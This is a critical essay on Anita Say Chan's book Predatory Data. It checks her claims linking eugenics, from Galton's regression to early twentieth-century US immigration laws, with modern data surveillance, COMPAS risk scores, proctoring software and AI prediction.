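# Anita Say Chan's Predatory Data: eugenics, Big Tech and community alternatives

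## Anita Say Chan, her book and the eugenics it starts from

Anita Say Chan is a scholar of information and media at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Her book *Predatory Data* came out on 7 January 2025 with the subtitle *Eugenics in Big Tech and Our Fight for an Independent Future*. In it she argues that today's data industry carries on methods and aims of eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children and, in many countries, who may enter. She also writes about people who refused those methods. She says that more than a century ago, immigrants, feminists and others outside the universities were already developing different ways of gathering and using data, which local groups still practise.

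Chan came to academic work from journalism. According to a University of Illinois profile, she took a first degree in journalism and women's studies at New York University and wrote for *The Village Voice* and *The Star-Ledger*. She then earned a doctorate from MIT's programme in history, anthropology, and science, technology and society (HASTS), which lists her as a 2008 graduate. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who writes about how people live with computers, advised her dissertation, *The Promiscuity of Freedom* (2008). Chan's first book, *Networking Peripheries*, about digital technology in Peru, came out in 2014.

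Chan was already an associate professor in Illinois's Department of Media and Cinema Studies when she also joined the information sciences faculty in March 2019, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Chan joins iSchool faculty* (2019). She was still an associate professor when *Predatory Data* appeared. Her promotion to full professor took effect on 16 August 2025, according to the school's *Nine faculty receive new appointments* (2025). She founded and directs the Community Data Clinic at Illinois. STS Infrastructures' *Anita Say Chan* (2024) lists her as a faculty affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, for 2020–21. The institute still called her an affiliate in April 2025, when it hosted *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025), an online talk about the book.

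### The book and its thesis

University of California Press sells *Predatory Data* as a 262-page paperback and offers the e-book for free. According to the publisher's open-access page, the book was peer reviewed and carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share it unaltered for non-commercial purposes. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences reported that the Association of American Publishers named it a finalist in the computing and information sciences category of its 2026 PROSE Awards.

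According to its table of contents, *Predatory Data* has six chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. The first three are about eugenics and its successors. They go from immigration and the turn-of-the-century panic over "race suicide" to monitoring and design in the "future city", and then to what Chan calls techno-eugenics, the eugenic ideas of human ranking she finds in the technology industry. The last three cover feminist and immigrant data work, alliances built around it, and community data projects. The conclusion is a "playbook" of tactics. The fifth tactic, which Porchlight published in *An Excerpt from Predatory Data*, is a defence of "improbable worlds", Chan's phrase for communities and outcomes that survive despite unfavourable numbers or politics.

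Chan argues that eugenicists developed a way of treating people as data. They recorded people, sorted them by supposed worth, predicted what they and their children would become, and excluded or controlled those they judged unfit. She says technology companies and governments now do much the same with better machines, and harm the same sorts of people. None of this was inevitable, in her view, because other people were collecting data for other purposes throughout.

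Chan defines predatory data as research methods and uses of data that have become habitual, and that exploit vulnerable people and abuse power "through datafication and prediction operations", according to *Chan Authors New Book Linking Eugenics, Big Tech*, a release carried by NCSA, the university's supercomputing centre. Datafication means turning people's lives and conduct into records to count, compare and use for prediction. Because the practice must be habitual, a single leak or blunder would not qualify. The definition covers universities as well as companies, since it includes research methods. It doesn't require a computer, so a clerk with a card index can practise predatory data, which allows Chan to cover the 1890s and the 2020s in one book. The definition also includes a moral judgement, so establishing that a practice is predatory means showing who held the power and who got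 hurt, not just naming the technique.

Descriptions of the book differ on how strong a historical claim Chan makes. University of California Press advertises a "direct line" from the eugenicists' techniques to today's. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2024) took her to say that the data economy is a "direct product" of eugenics. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray, in an endorsement printed by the publisher, writes of "striking parallels". A parallel is much easier to establish than a line of descent, because two institutions can both photograph people, file them and rank them without either having learned it from the other. Establishing descent requires showing that people, laws, instruments or ideas passed from one to the next. Much of the argument over Chan's book is about which of these her evidence supports.

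### Galton's idea and what became of it

Eugenics begins with Francis Galton, an English gentleman-scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin. In his 1865 magazine essay *Hereditary Talent and Character*, Galton set out to show that breeding could shape the human mind as surely as it shapes the bodies of dogs and cattle. He admitted he had no experiments to support this, and instead counted how many people in biographical dictionaries were related to each other.

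In one such work he found 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853, with 102 family relationships among them, about one in six. Galton saw the objection that an eminent man's son gets a better start, above all in politics and the army, so he narrowed the count to science and literature, where he thought success was open to all. He found that 51 of 330 distinguished men in those fields had distinguished relations. He guessed that only about one in 3,000 students educated in Europe over those four centuries had become eminent, so the clustering in families looked overwhelming to him.

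The clustering was real, but Galton's counts cannot show that ancestry explains it, because relatives also share a house, a library, a name and a circle of acquaintance. He wrote that in science and letters there was no favour "beyond the advantage of a good education", but that is a very large advantage to set aside. In the law, he credited 13 of 39 Lord Chancellors, the heads of the English judiciary, with kinsmen of great eminence and took this as proof of inherited ability, though several of those kinsmen were judges, well placed to help a young barrister.

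Chan discusses the same essay in a commentary for Political Research Associates' *The Public Eye* (2025), focusing on its politics. In her account, Galton complains that welfare kept the weak alive and "deteriorated" the breed, and he wants people like himself to have the power to monitor the population, collect data on it and engineer it. She quotes him on the "galaxy of genius" that might result. Her paraphrase is looser than it looks. In Galton's text, the exclamation about a "galaxy of genius" is part of a comparison with the money breeders spent on horses and cattle, and the scheme he imagined was public examinations followed by endowed marriages between the winners. Chan calls this "surveillance". Her reading stretches the source but has some basis in it, because a state that tests its young people and pays the top scorers to have children together is sorting a population by measured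 merit.

Galton returned to the subject in *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton* quotes a passage from the book in which he calls it a duty to humanity to investigate and use this power over later generations. Law & Liberty notes that he named the project "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "well born".

Hundreds of American universities came to teach eugenics, Chan writes, and the Publishers Weekly reviewer picks out Harvard, Northwestern and Berkeley from her account as places where it became an authoritative field of study. From 1910 the Eugenics Record Office, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, collected large numbers of family histories and filed them by trait. Eugenicists backed immigration controls and intelligence testing, and campaigned for compulsory sterilisation. Between 1907 and 1917, by Chan's count, 15 states passed laws that allowed sterilisation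 of convicted criminals and of mentally ill or disabled people in state custody, and the number of states eventually exceeded 30. Under California's law, doctors sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Chan describes them as largely working-class, Latina, Indigenous and Black women in prisons or institutions.

### Where the statistics come in

A law that lets the state sterilise a woman because of the children she might have rests on a prediction of what those children would be like. In Galton's day nobody knew the mechanism of heredity, so the only evidence was how closely relatives resembled each other. Measuring this resemblance required many records and mathematics for comparing them. Chan's 2025 essay covers Galton's politics, the border and the sterilisation laws, but not this mathematics, which is described in Galton's own papers and in writing on the history of statistics.

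The central document is Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, from 1886. He had offered prizes to the public for family records, and kept quiet about this particular inquiry so as not to bias the returns. They gave him the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, and averaged each couple into a single figure, the "mid-parent". The average height in his population was 68¼ inches. Then he compared how far the parents stood from that average with how far their children did, and found that the children's deviation was, on average, two-thirds of the parents':

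predicted height of child = average + ⅔ × (mid-parent height − average)

A couple whose mid-parent height is 71¼ inches is 3 inches above average. Two-thirds of 3 is 2, so the formula puts their children at 70¼ inches, taller than most people but closer to the average than their parents. It puts the children of a couple 3 inches below average at 2 inches below. Galton called this movement towards the middle "regression", and statisticians still use the word for the family of methods that predict one quantity from another. He also designed a device of pulleys and weights to do the calculation. His chart, *Rate of Regression in Hereditary Stature*, labels it a "Forecaster of Stature".

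The forecast is for a group's average height, and individuals vary widely around it. Half of Galton's whole population were within 1.7 inches of the average. Among children of similar parents, half were within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. So knowing the parents' heights reduced the typical error in predicting one child's height by about a fifth of an inch.

Regression appears whenever two measurements are loosely related, whatever the cause, because most cases that are extreme on one measure are less extreme on the other. Galton thought it was a biological process in which children inherit from remote ancestors as well as from parents, and those ancestors, being ordinary on the whole, dilute the parents' unusual traits. But his own table also shows regression from sons to parents. Men who were 3 inches taller than average had mid-parents who were, on average, only 1 inch taller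 than average. Dilution can't explain this, because parents inherit nothing from their sons.

Karl Pearson, a London mathematician who became Galton's disciple and biographer, expressed this looseness as a number. His form of the correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For Galton's heights, it is the square root of the product of the two ratios, ⅔ and ⅓, or about 0.47. Since the coefficient has no units, Pearson could compare correlations in height with correlations in anything else that someone had scored. In a 1903 lecture he reported that brothers and sisters resembled each other about as closely in their teachers' ratings of ability and character as in their bodily measurements, and concluded that mind and body are inherited to the same degree. That conclusion does not follow, because brothers and sisters grow up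 in one home and often have the same teachers, and a correlation alone cannot show whether inheritance, home or teachers produced the resemblance.

The mathematician Aubrey Clayton thinks this was no innocent slip. In *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Clayton argues that Galton, Pearson and their younger colleague Ronald Fisher used correlation to draw causal conclusions from observation alone, often in the service of eugenics, and that the concept was designed to invite this confusion. The writer in Law & Liberty suggests, more mildly, that such men grew so used to handling people as categories and frequencies that they slid into eugenics and racism. The 1886 paper gives some support to both views. Galton chose height because upbringing affected it little and couples hardly considered it when they married, so he knew what could spoil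 the inference. Yet he said on the first page that he believed the same law governed every simple quality that all people possess in unequal degrees, though neither reason for choosing height applies to talent.

The arithmetic gives a height, and 70¼ inches is neither better nor worse than 66¼ unless somebody prefers tall people. A sterilisation order requires a further belief that intelligence or virtue behaves like height, and a legislature willing to act on it. Galton's result was in some ways awkward for his own cause. He wrote that regression "tells heavily against the full hereditary transmission of any gift", and the same applied to defects. He pointed out that the ablest child of one gifted couple was unlikely to match the ablest among the children of very many ordinary couples. He still believed in breeding, reasoning that a gifted couple had a much better chance of having a gifted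 child than an ordinary couple did.

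## Immigration records, eugenics and modern surveillance

Much of Chan's historical argument concerns immigration control. In her Fall 2025 essay for *The Public Eye*, the magazine of Political Research Associates, she describes a sequence that she thinks began in the 1870s and is now repeating. Campaigners call a group a threat. Officials collect records on its members, supposedly to tell the good ones from the bad, and then use the records to justify keeping the group out. Once the public is used to these methods, the state uses them against other people. Chan traces this pattern from the treatment of Chinese women in 1875 through intelligence tests, immigration quotas and forced sterilisation to the Department of Homeland Security in 2025.

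Chan calls this the eugenicists' "playbook", which implies that eugenicists devised it. Governments could have done everything she describes with little involvement from eugenicists, so each step needs checking for both what happened and who was behind it.

### The Page Act and its photographs

Chan starts with the Page Act of 1875, which she says relied on eugenic arguments about Chinese character. In her account, the act introduced the world's first biometric, photographic system for tracking immigrants, and Chinese women had to supply photographs and documents to show that they were not prostitutes. Campaigners blamed these women for 90 per cent of venereal disease in cities such as San Francisco, a figure Chan calls impossible.

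The law, officially titled *An act supplementary to the acts in relation to immigration*, required the American consul at the port of departure to find out whether an emigrant from "China, Japan, or any Oriental country" had agreed to work in the United States "for lewd and immoral purposes". If so, the consul had to refuse the certificate needed for the voyage. Anyone who imported women for prostitution faced up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The act also barred convicts and punished people who contracted to supply illegally imported "cooly" labour, meaning Asian workers bound by contract.

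Chan is right that the women were photographed, but the act does not contain the word "photograph". Officials added that requirement themselves, as the legal scholar Laura Moy explains in *Measured as Criminals and Labeled as Tea* (2025), drawing on the historian Anna Pegler-Gordon. The consul inspected each woman and issued a certificate with her picture on it. When she landed, officials questioned her again and compared her face with the photograph to make sure she was the person the consul had approved. The officials' addition arguably helps Chan's wider case, since it means surveillance grew beyond what Congress had written into the law.

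Eugenic influence is much harder to find. The Page Act is older than the word "eugenics" and the movement's American institutions. Galton's first essay on breeding talent appeared ten years before the act, so influence was possible, but Chan's essay names no eugenicist who wrote, promoted or administered it. She quotes a description of Chinese women as the source of a "terrible pollution of the blood" and calls it eugenic propaganda. The writer may have meant the phrase literally, because there was a panic about venereal disease at the time.

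Racial restriction is also older than Galton's ideas. Congress limited naturalisation to "free white persons" in 1790, before he was born, and passed a law against the "coolie" trade in 1862, three years before his first essay. Labour politics mattered too. Batzell (2020), in *Free Labour Capitalism Anti Slavery Origins of Chinese Exclusion*, argues that California's Workingmen's movement was pivotal in pushing the national parties to support the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. The movement used the language of anti-slavery to attack corporations, corrupt politicians and Chinese labour. Moy adds the widespread belief that Chinese immigrants would not assimilate, worked for low wages and deterred the European immigrants whom white Americans preferred.

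In the debates Chan quotes, Senator Sanders of Montana comes closest to eugenic language. In 1892 he wanted the Chinese in America "diminished to extinction", citing their civilisation, religion, industry and way of life. The laws were still racist, but someone who wanted Chinese workers gone because they undercut his wages didn't need a theory of heredity. When eugenicists later took up immigration, a system of racial exclusion was already in place.

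### A constable's album in Downieville

John T. Mason, a lawman in the Californian gold-rush town of Downieville, kept an album of Chinese residents of Sierra County. According to the Online Archive of California's *Photograph Album of Chinese Men and Women in Sierra County*, the album holds 176 identification photographs taken between 1890 and 1930, most of them in 1894, with names, ages, heights, occupations and physical marks.

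Publishers Weekly's reviewer reports that Chan treats these residents as the first population monitored through data collection. The reviewer says they were monitored because eugenicists controlled policy and attributed the community's supposed vices to heredity.

The album has a more bureaucratic origin. The Geary Act of 1892 required Chinese labourers already in the country to register and carry a certificate of residence in order to stay. Chinese associations organised a boycott, and by September 1893 only 13,243 of 106,688 people had registered, according to Moy's article. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States*, and Congress then added a photograph requirement. Lawmakers claimed that Chinese people looked too alike to be identified by a written description. The certificate cost a dollar and the four photographs 45 cents each, nearly three days' wages for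 a labourer earning a dollar a day.

In February 1894 Mason's son-in-law, a photographer called D. D. Beatty, came to Downieville and photographed more than 150 people in under two weeks. Mason pasted prints into his book. In an article excerpted by the history site Bunk, the journalist Michael Luo quotes some of the physical descriptions: "little finger of right hand crooked", "mole under right ear". Mason went on adding notes for years, although no law required a local official to keep such records. He wrote that a 55-year-old housekeeper, Ung Gook, had "Gone to China for good 1900", and that a man who left in 1906 had been "told never to come back". He marked 21 people as dead.

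The historian Erika Lee (2017), in *National Library Week*, attributed the book to Beatty, whom she took for a federal immigration inspector. The archive credits Mason, and Beatty had a photographic studio in Grass Valley. The attribution matters because an inspector's journal would be part of the federal system, whereas Mason's is a local lawman's private use of photographs that people were required to have taken for another purpose.

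That makes Downieville good evidence for Chan's point that surveillance spreads, but poor evidence for eugenics. Mason's notes identify people and track where they went, and the published descriptions of the album mention no ranking by hereditary worth or predictions about anyone's children. Downieville also cannot be the earliest case, because by Chan's account officials had been photographing Chinese women since the Page Act. The reviewer may have compressed her argument.

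### Goddard's tests and the 1917 act

Henry Goddard, a psychologist and eugenicist, directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people then labelled "feeble-minded". Chan writes that he helped make intelligence tests a requirement of the 1917 Immigration Act, after biased examinations at Ellis Island had led him to conclude that more than 80 per cent of non-Nordic immigrants were feeble-minded.

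The percentage comes from tests of only 152 people: 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. Several of Goddard's staff gave the tests at Ellis Island over two and a half months in 1913, as The Survey reported in September 1917. The proportion classed as feeble-minded ranged from 79 per cent of the Italians to 87 per cent of the Russians. On the most favourable interpretation, The Survey reported, it was still two in five. The groups were so small that one person changed the Hungarian result by more than four percentage points. Goddard's team had also passed over people who seemed obviously feeble-minded or obviously normal, so the results could not give a rate for immigrants in general, or even for those four nationalities.

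Chan is wrong about the test in the *Immigration Act* (1917), which was a literacy test. It required immigrants over 16 to read 30 to 40 ordinary words in a language of their choice, with Hebrew and Yiddish expressly allowed. The Act exempted people fleeing religious persecution and many relatives, including wives, mothers and fathers over 55. The test measured schooling, and since literacy was rising across Europe, it probably kept out rather few people.

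Chan's claim has some basis. The same section of the act excluded "feeble-minded persons", people of "constitutional psychopathic inferiority" and anyone whom the examining surgeon certified as mentally defective. Mullan (1917), in *Mental Examination of Immigrants*, describes Public Health Service doctors checking the mental and physical condition of arrivals at Ellis Island, and the following year the government issued the Surgeon General's *Manual of the mental examination of aliens* (1918). Mental examination was therefore part of the border system, but the exclusion clauses didn't prescribe an intelligence test.

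The dates also count against Goddard's supposed influence. The act became law on 5 February 1917, and The Survey says his results first appeared that September. Members of Congress could have heard about the results earlier, but they could not have read the published study before voting.

Chan also writes that the 1917 and 1924 acts introduced race-based quotas, but the 1917 act's exclusion clauses contain none. They barred people born in a zone of Asia defined by latitude and longitude, except those in certain occupations, such as doctors, students and merchants. Quotas followed in 1921. Paupers, whom Chan lists among the newly recognised threats, had been excluded since 1891.

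### The dispute over 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe by basing quotas on the 1890 census, taken before most immigrants from those regions had arrived. Whether intelligence testing influenced the act has long been disputed.

During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes organised mass intelligence testing of army recruits, and men from southern and eastern Europe scored badly. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould (1981) wrote that the congressional debates frequently invoked these results, and that without them and eugenic propaganda, Congress might never have considered immigration quotas aimed at supposedly inferior nations.

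Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein re-examined the record in a 1983 article in *American Psychologist* and disagreed. They found no mention of intelligence testing in the act and only one in more than 600 pages of floor debate, which other members criticised. They added that most testers had not called for such a law. The article persuaded a writer at the economics site Econlib (2011), who had thought the timing suspicious. Steven Gelb, Garland Allen and colleagues replied in 1986 that Snyderman and Herrnstein had separated the tests too sharply from the eugenics movement that promoted them.

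Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, provides strong evidence for the reply. He served as "expert eugenics agent" to the House immigration committee, which handled the bill, and supplied it with statistics on the foreign-born in asylums and prisons. Eugenicists could therefore have helped to shape the law, as Chan argues, even if Snyderman and Herrnstein are right that Congress paid little attention to test scores. Her essay relies on Goddard and on Madison Grant, whose anti-immigrant bestseller *The Passing of the Great Race* came out in 1916. It never mentions Laughlin, who would have supported her case better. It remains uncertain how much any of these men added to the effects of labour pressure, wartime nationalism and prejudice, since Congress had been excluding Asians for decades without their help.

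### Which way the methods travelled

In Chan's historical sequence, methods tried on immigrants later reach citizens, and sterilisation is the last step. Her own dates contradict this order, because the first state sterilisation law came in 1907, six years before Goddard's staff did their testing at Ellis Island and 17 years before the 1924 immigration act. Legislators also aimed sterilisation laws at prisoners and patients from the start.

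Other tools used on immigrants were first developed for different groups. In the early 1900s immigration officials adopted the Bertillon system, which a French criminologist had devised to track criminals. Moy quotes a Chinese visitor's account of officials photographing people from several sides and then measuring their skulls, limbs, fingers and toes while they stood naked. Officials abandoned the system in 1907 or 1908 because they lacked the staff. Intelligence testing began with Alfred Binet's work on French schoolchildren, and Goddard used it on the residents of Vineland before he took it to Ellis Island.

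Photographic registration fits Chan's order better. Moy considers Chinese Americans the first people the US government systematically photographed, and identity photographs later became normal for everybody. The other practices seem more to have been borrowed back and forth among prisons, asylums, schools and immigration stations, which all held people who were in no position to refuse. The diagnosis of feeble-mindedness also spread this way. A doctor could use it to turn away an immigrant at Ellis Island, and an institution could use it to justify sterilising an American.

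### CBP Home and ImmigrationOS

Chan's present-day case begins in February 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security launched a $200 million advertising campaign. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, told undocumented immigrants that the government would hunt them down, fine them nearly $1,000 a day and deport them. Those who registered through CBP Home, a Customs and Border Protection app, and left at once might be able to come back legally. Chan compares this to the Page Act because immigrants must again prove themselves "good" by submitting to the state's scrutiny.

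The consular screening of Chinese women in 1875 does resemble CBP Home, but it allowed women who satisfied the consul to board a ship to America. People who use CBP Home hand over personal details in order to leave, with only a possibility of return. Mason's notes on who had "gone to China" are closer to CBP Home in purpose.

Her other example is Palantir, a company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. Chan writes that it received $113 million in federal spending in the first four months of Trump's second term, including a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. She says the system would combine tax filings, Social Security numbers and immigration records into real-time profiles for choosing whom to detain. She calls Palantir a facial recognition company, which is misleading, because its main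 business is software that combines and searches its customers' data. ImmigrationOS is worrying because it combines records in this way. An immigrant who gives the tax authority an address in order to pay tax may also be giving it to ICE. A tax official was involved in Downieville too, where a deputy tax collector handled the registration in 1894.

The merging might extend beyond immigrants. Chan cites reports from May 2025 that the administration was talking to Palantir about a parallel database on American citizens. Mijente, a civil rights organisation, said the company had tested its technology on immigrant and overpoliced communities and was now applying the lessons to everyone else. The database was only under discussion, but this is the best modern example of her last step. The budget law of July 2025 also provided ample funding, with $168 billion for immigration and border enforcement,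 nearly five times the earlier $34 billion. That included $5.9 billion for new border surveillance technology.

Chan also points out that the deportation campaign has swept up legal residents, students and citizens, and says this is "by design". In the same issue of *The Public Eye*, the journalist Jessica Pishko describes one such case. In April 2025 the Florida highway patrol arrested Juan Carlos Lopez-Gomez, a 20-year-old born in the United States. His mother brought his birth certificate to court, but the judge said she had no power to release him. ICE eventually let him go. The case is alarming, but nothing in Pishko's account involves Palantir's software, and we can't tell from one wrongful arrest whether it was intended or was a mistake that nobody had much incentive to prevent.

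Pishko's article also provides evidence linking a eugenicist to present-day immigration enforcement. John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor and self-taught eugenicist, founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform in the late 1970s. According to Pishko, one of its lawyers was the main drafter of the 1996 immigration law, which created the programme that lets local police act as immigration officers. Florida's agencies have joined that programme in large numbers. Chan offers no similar evidence for CBP Home or ImmigrationOS, and their resemblance to older systems is not enough to establish a link.

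### Reviews and earlier books

Publishers Weekly called the book "illuminating and unsettling" and described the data economy as a "direct product" of eugenics. In her essay, Chan makes the much narrower claim that the data economy underpinning the US immigration system began with eugenic ideas and techniques. This is easier to prove because it doesn't cover industries such as online advertising and credit scoring, which have commercial histories of their own.

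The review is one admiring paragraph and doesn't check the book's historical claims. Critical scholarly reviews are hard to find, and the academics the publisher quotes are endorsing the book. The objections about the Page Act's photographs, the literacy test and the order of the sterilisation laws come from comparing Chan's essay with the statutes and with her own dates, not from a published critic.

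Earlier books make it hard to accept University of California Press's advertising claim that *Predatory Data* is the first book to draw the "direct line" from eugenics to big data. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's *Discriminating Data* (2021) had already connected Galton and Pearson's correlation methods with the way current systems sort and predict people. *How Data Happened* (2023), by Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, covered Galton, eugenics and intelligence testing in a history that runs from early statistics to machine learning and the advertising-funded internet. Chan's book is more unusual in starting from immigration control and in giving half its chapters to people who collected data for other purposes.

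## AI prediction and the futures of the tech elite

Chan's historical case is about officials who judged people by the group they came from, and she criticizes today's AI for judging everyone by what has been most common so far. In the conclusion of *Predatory Data*, she argues that map routes, shopping recommendations and chatbot answers all come from systems that calculate the most probable solution from a dataset. She calls the resulting future a "probable world". Since most datasets hold more of what majorities have said, bought and done, the most probable answer tends to be the majority's.

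Chan argues that an AI prediction may be false, for instance because the system has too many or too few records of some group. It may also be accurate and still do harm by carrying an existing hierarchy into the future. She also describes a slower effect in music, where platforms measure tastes at scale, producers write for those tastes, and less predictable work disappears.

But the argument leaves out how engineers turn probabilities into answers, and whether Chan's claim is true depends on this as well as on prediction itself. Suppose 70 out of 100 people compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor, and the other 30 give other answers. A model that copies these proportions will produce a river 70 times in 100. The kind of model Chan's claim describes always gives the most likely answer, so it will produce a river every time and never any of the minority's answers.

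### COMPAS and Proctorio

Chan's first example is COMPAS, a score that judges in several US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She writes that it wrongly overpredicted future crime by Black people and underpredicted it by white people, and cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The journalists obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of it. Their counts give these rates:

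| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The disparity in the third row caused the scandal. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Even after adjusting for earlier crimes, later offending, age and sex, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score.

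The developer, Northpointe, pointed to the second row. In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that a fair score should mean roughly the same thing whoever receives it, and that COMPAS met that standard. A judge can't yet know who will reoffend, so they need to know how often a flag is right. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, also rejected the charge of bias and called ProPublica's statistics faulty.

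Both sides can be right about their own row. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the score fails to flag. Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 325 of them. For a PPV of 0.6, it must also wrongly flag about 217 people, or 43 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 195 of them and wrongly flags 130 people, or 19 per cent of the 700 who do not reoffend. The score is equally reliable in both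 groups by Northpointe's standard, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

The difference in base rates also accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the whole sample's PPV (61 per cent) and FNR (37 per cent) for both races, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants.

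Chan's word "overpredict" is misleading for what ProPublica found. Flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were far more likely to have been flagged, and some of them may have waited in jail as a result. The one good defence of the word is that the data record arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests well and still exaggerate Black defendants' risk of committing crimes.

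Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The figures in the first two rows of the table are therefore too high, but the false positive and miss rates in the last two are barely affected.

COMPAS is a poor illustration of the probable world, however. The formula doesn't include group size, so a large majority with a high arrest rate would suffer the same false alarms. A simpler objection is that COMPAS isn't very accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it rated the reoffender as higher risk 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

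Her second example comes from her own university, Illinois, which used Proctorio to monitor students through their webcams during online exams. Chan writes that the software flagged too many students of colour and students with visual impairments for cheating. She cites a 2021 article by the journalist Colleen Flaherty but gives no rates. The Verge reported in January 2021 that the university would drop Proctorio after that summer, following complaints about privacy, discrimination and accessibility. Complaints are a good reason to investigate, but measuring overflagging requires knowing how many students in each group the software flagged and how many had cheated.

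Proctorio still suits Chan's argument better than COMPAS does. Software that flags suspicious behaviour needs some standard for how students normally act in an exam. A student who leans close to the screen to read it departs from that standard for reasons unrelated to cheating.

### What current models repeat and what they invent

Chan includes large language models among her probable-world systems. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues (2025) later tested how varied such models' output is. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. For one request, which asked for a metaphor about time, they took 50 answers from each of 25 models, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

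This is good evidence of narrowing, and users can't avoid it just by switching to a rival company's model, since models from different companies resembled each other. It is weaker evidence that the majority's view prevails. Few people would call time a weaver unprompted, so the metaphor looks more like a result of the models' similar training. Another of the study's findings is closer to Chan's concern. Automated raters, which developers use to train models, matched human judgements less well where people disagreed about which answer was better. If training reduces a range of tastes to one score, it is likely to neglect unusual ones.

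Those models are now old, but the problem remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which could worsen the narrowing where developers use models to judge other models' training data.

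However, one recent result would be hard to explain if models could only repeat what is common. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) on an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If the construction was new to such an experienced specialist, it can't have been the most common approach in the literature.

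Mathematics is unusual in that a checker will accept a correct proof however strange it looks, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs, even odd ones. Chan's claim holds up better for metaphors and plans to redesign a neighbourhood, for which nobody has a checker. She is also worried about whose view of the world prevails, and a new construction in complexity theory has little bearing on that.

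### Cognitive elites and cries of crisis

In the book's third chapter, *Of Merit, Metrics, and Myth* (2025), Chan turns to "cognitive elites". According to the New Statesman, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray introduced the category in *The Bell Curve* (1994), where they argued that intelligence was highly heritable and that differences between groups changed little over time. Herrnstein had also co-written the 1983 article playing down the influence of intelligence tests on the 1924 immigration law. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) predicted that a cognitive elite would come to rule the world as digital currency spread and nation-states declined. Durán (2025), in an essay of the same title, treats the book as essential for understanding Silicon Valley's hostility to democracy.

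In *Digital Eugenics under the Guise of Neutral Data*, a mostly admiring review in a Russian sociology journal, Belyaev (2026) says Chan portrays technology leaders who despise the weak and think superior intellect entitles them to shape everybody's future. Her examples include Peter Thiel's doubts about mass higher education and Elon Musk's sharing of "white genocide" memes in 2023. Publishers Weekly's reviewer says she connects these views to the eugenicists' argument that IQ tests had proved public education useless.

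The connection is weak in Thiel's case. Someone can think universities waste students' time and money while believing that good teaching works, whereas the eugenicists thought teaching was wasted on people born dull. The evidence against Musk is more direct. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he endorsed statements that students at predominantly Black universities had IQs approaching "borderline intellectual impairment" and should not become pilots. That is a ranking of groups by supposed intelligence, with a conclusion about what their members may do. (Chan should not get the credit for calling Musk a "techno-eugenicist", however. That wording, in an article about her book that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, is the journalist's.)

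Belyaev says critics could accuse Chan of stretching the term "techno-eugenics", since she applies it to things as different as biometric surveillance and billionaires' remarks. He defends her by arguing that all her examples involve strengthening "the best" at the expense of people considered superfluous. But by that test, much ordinary elitism would also count as eugenics.

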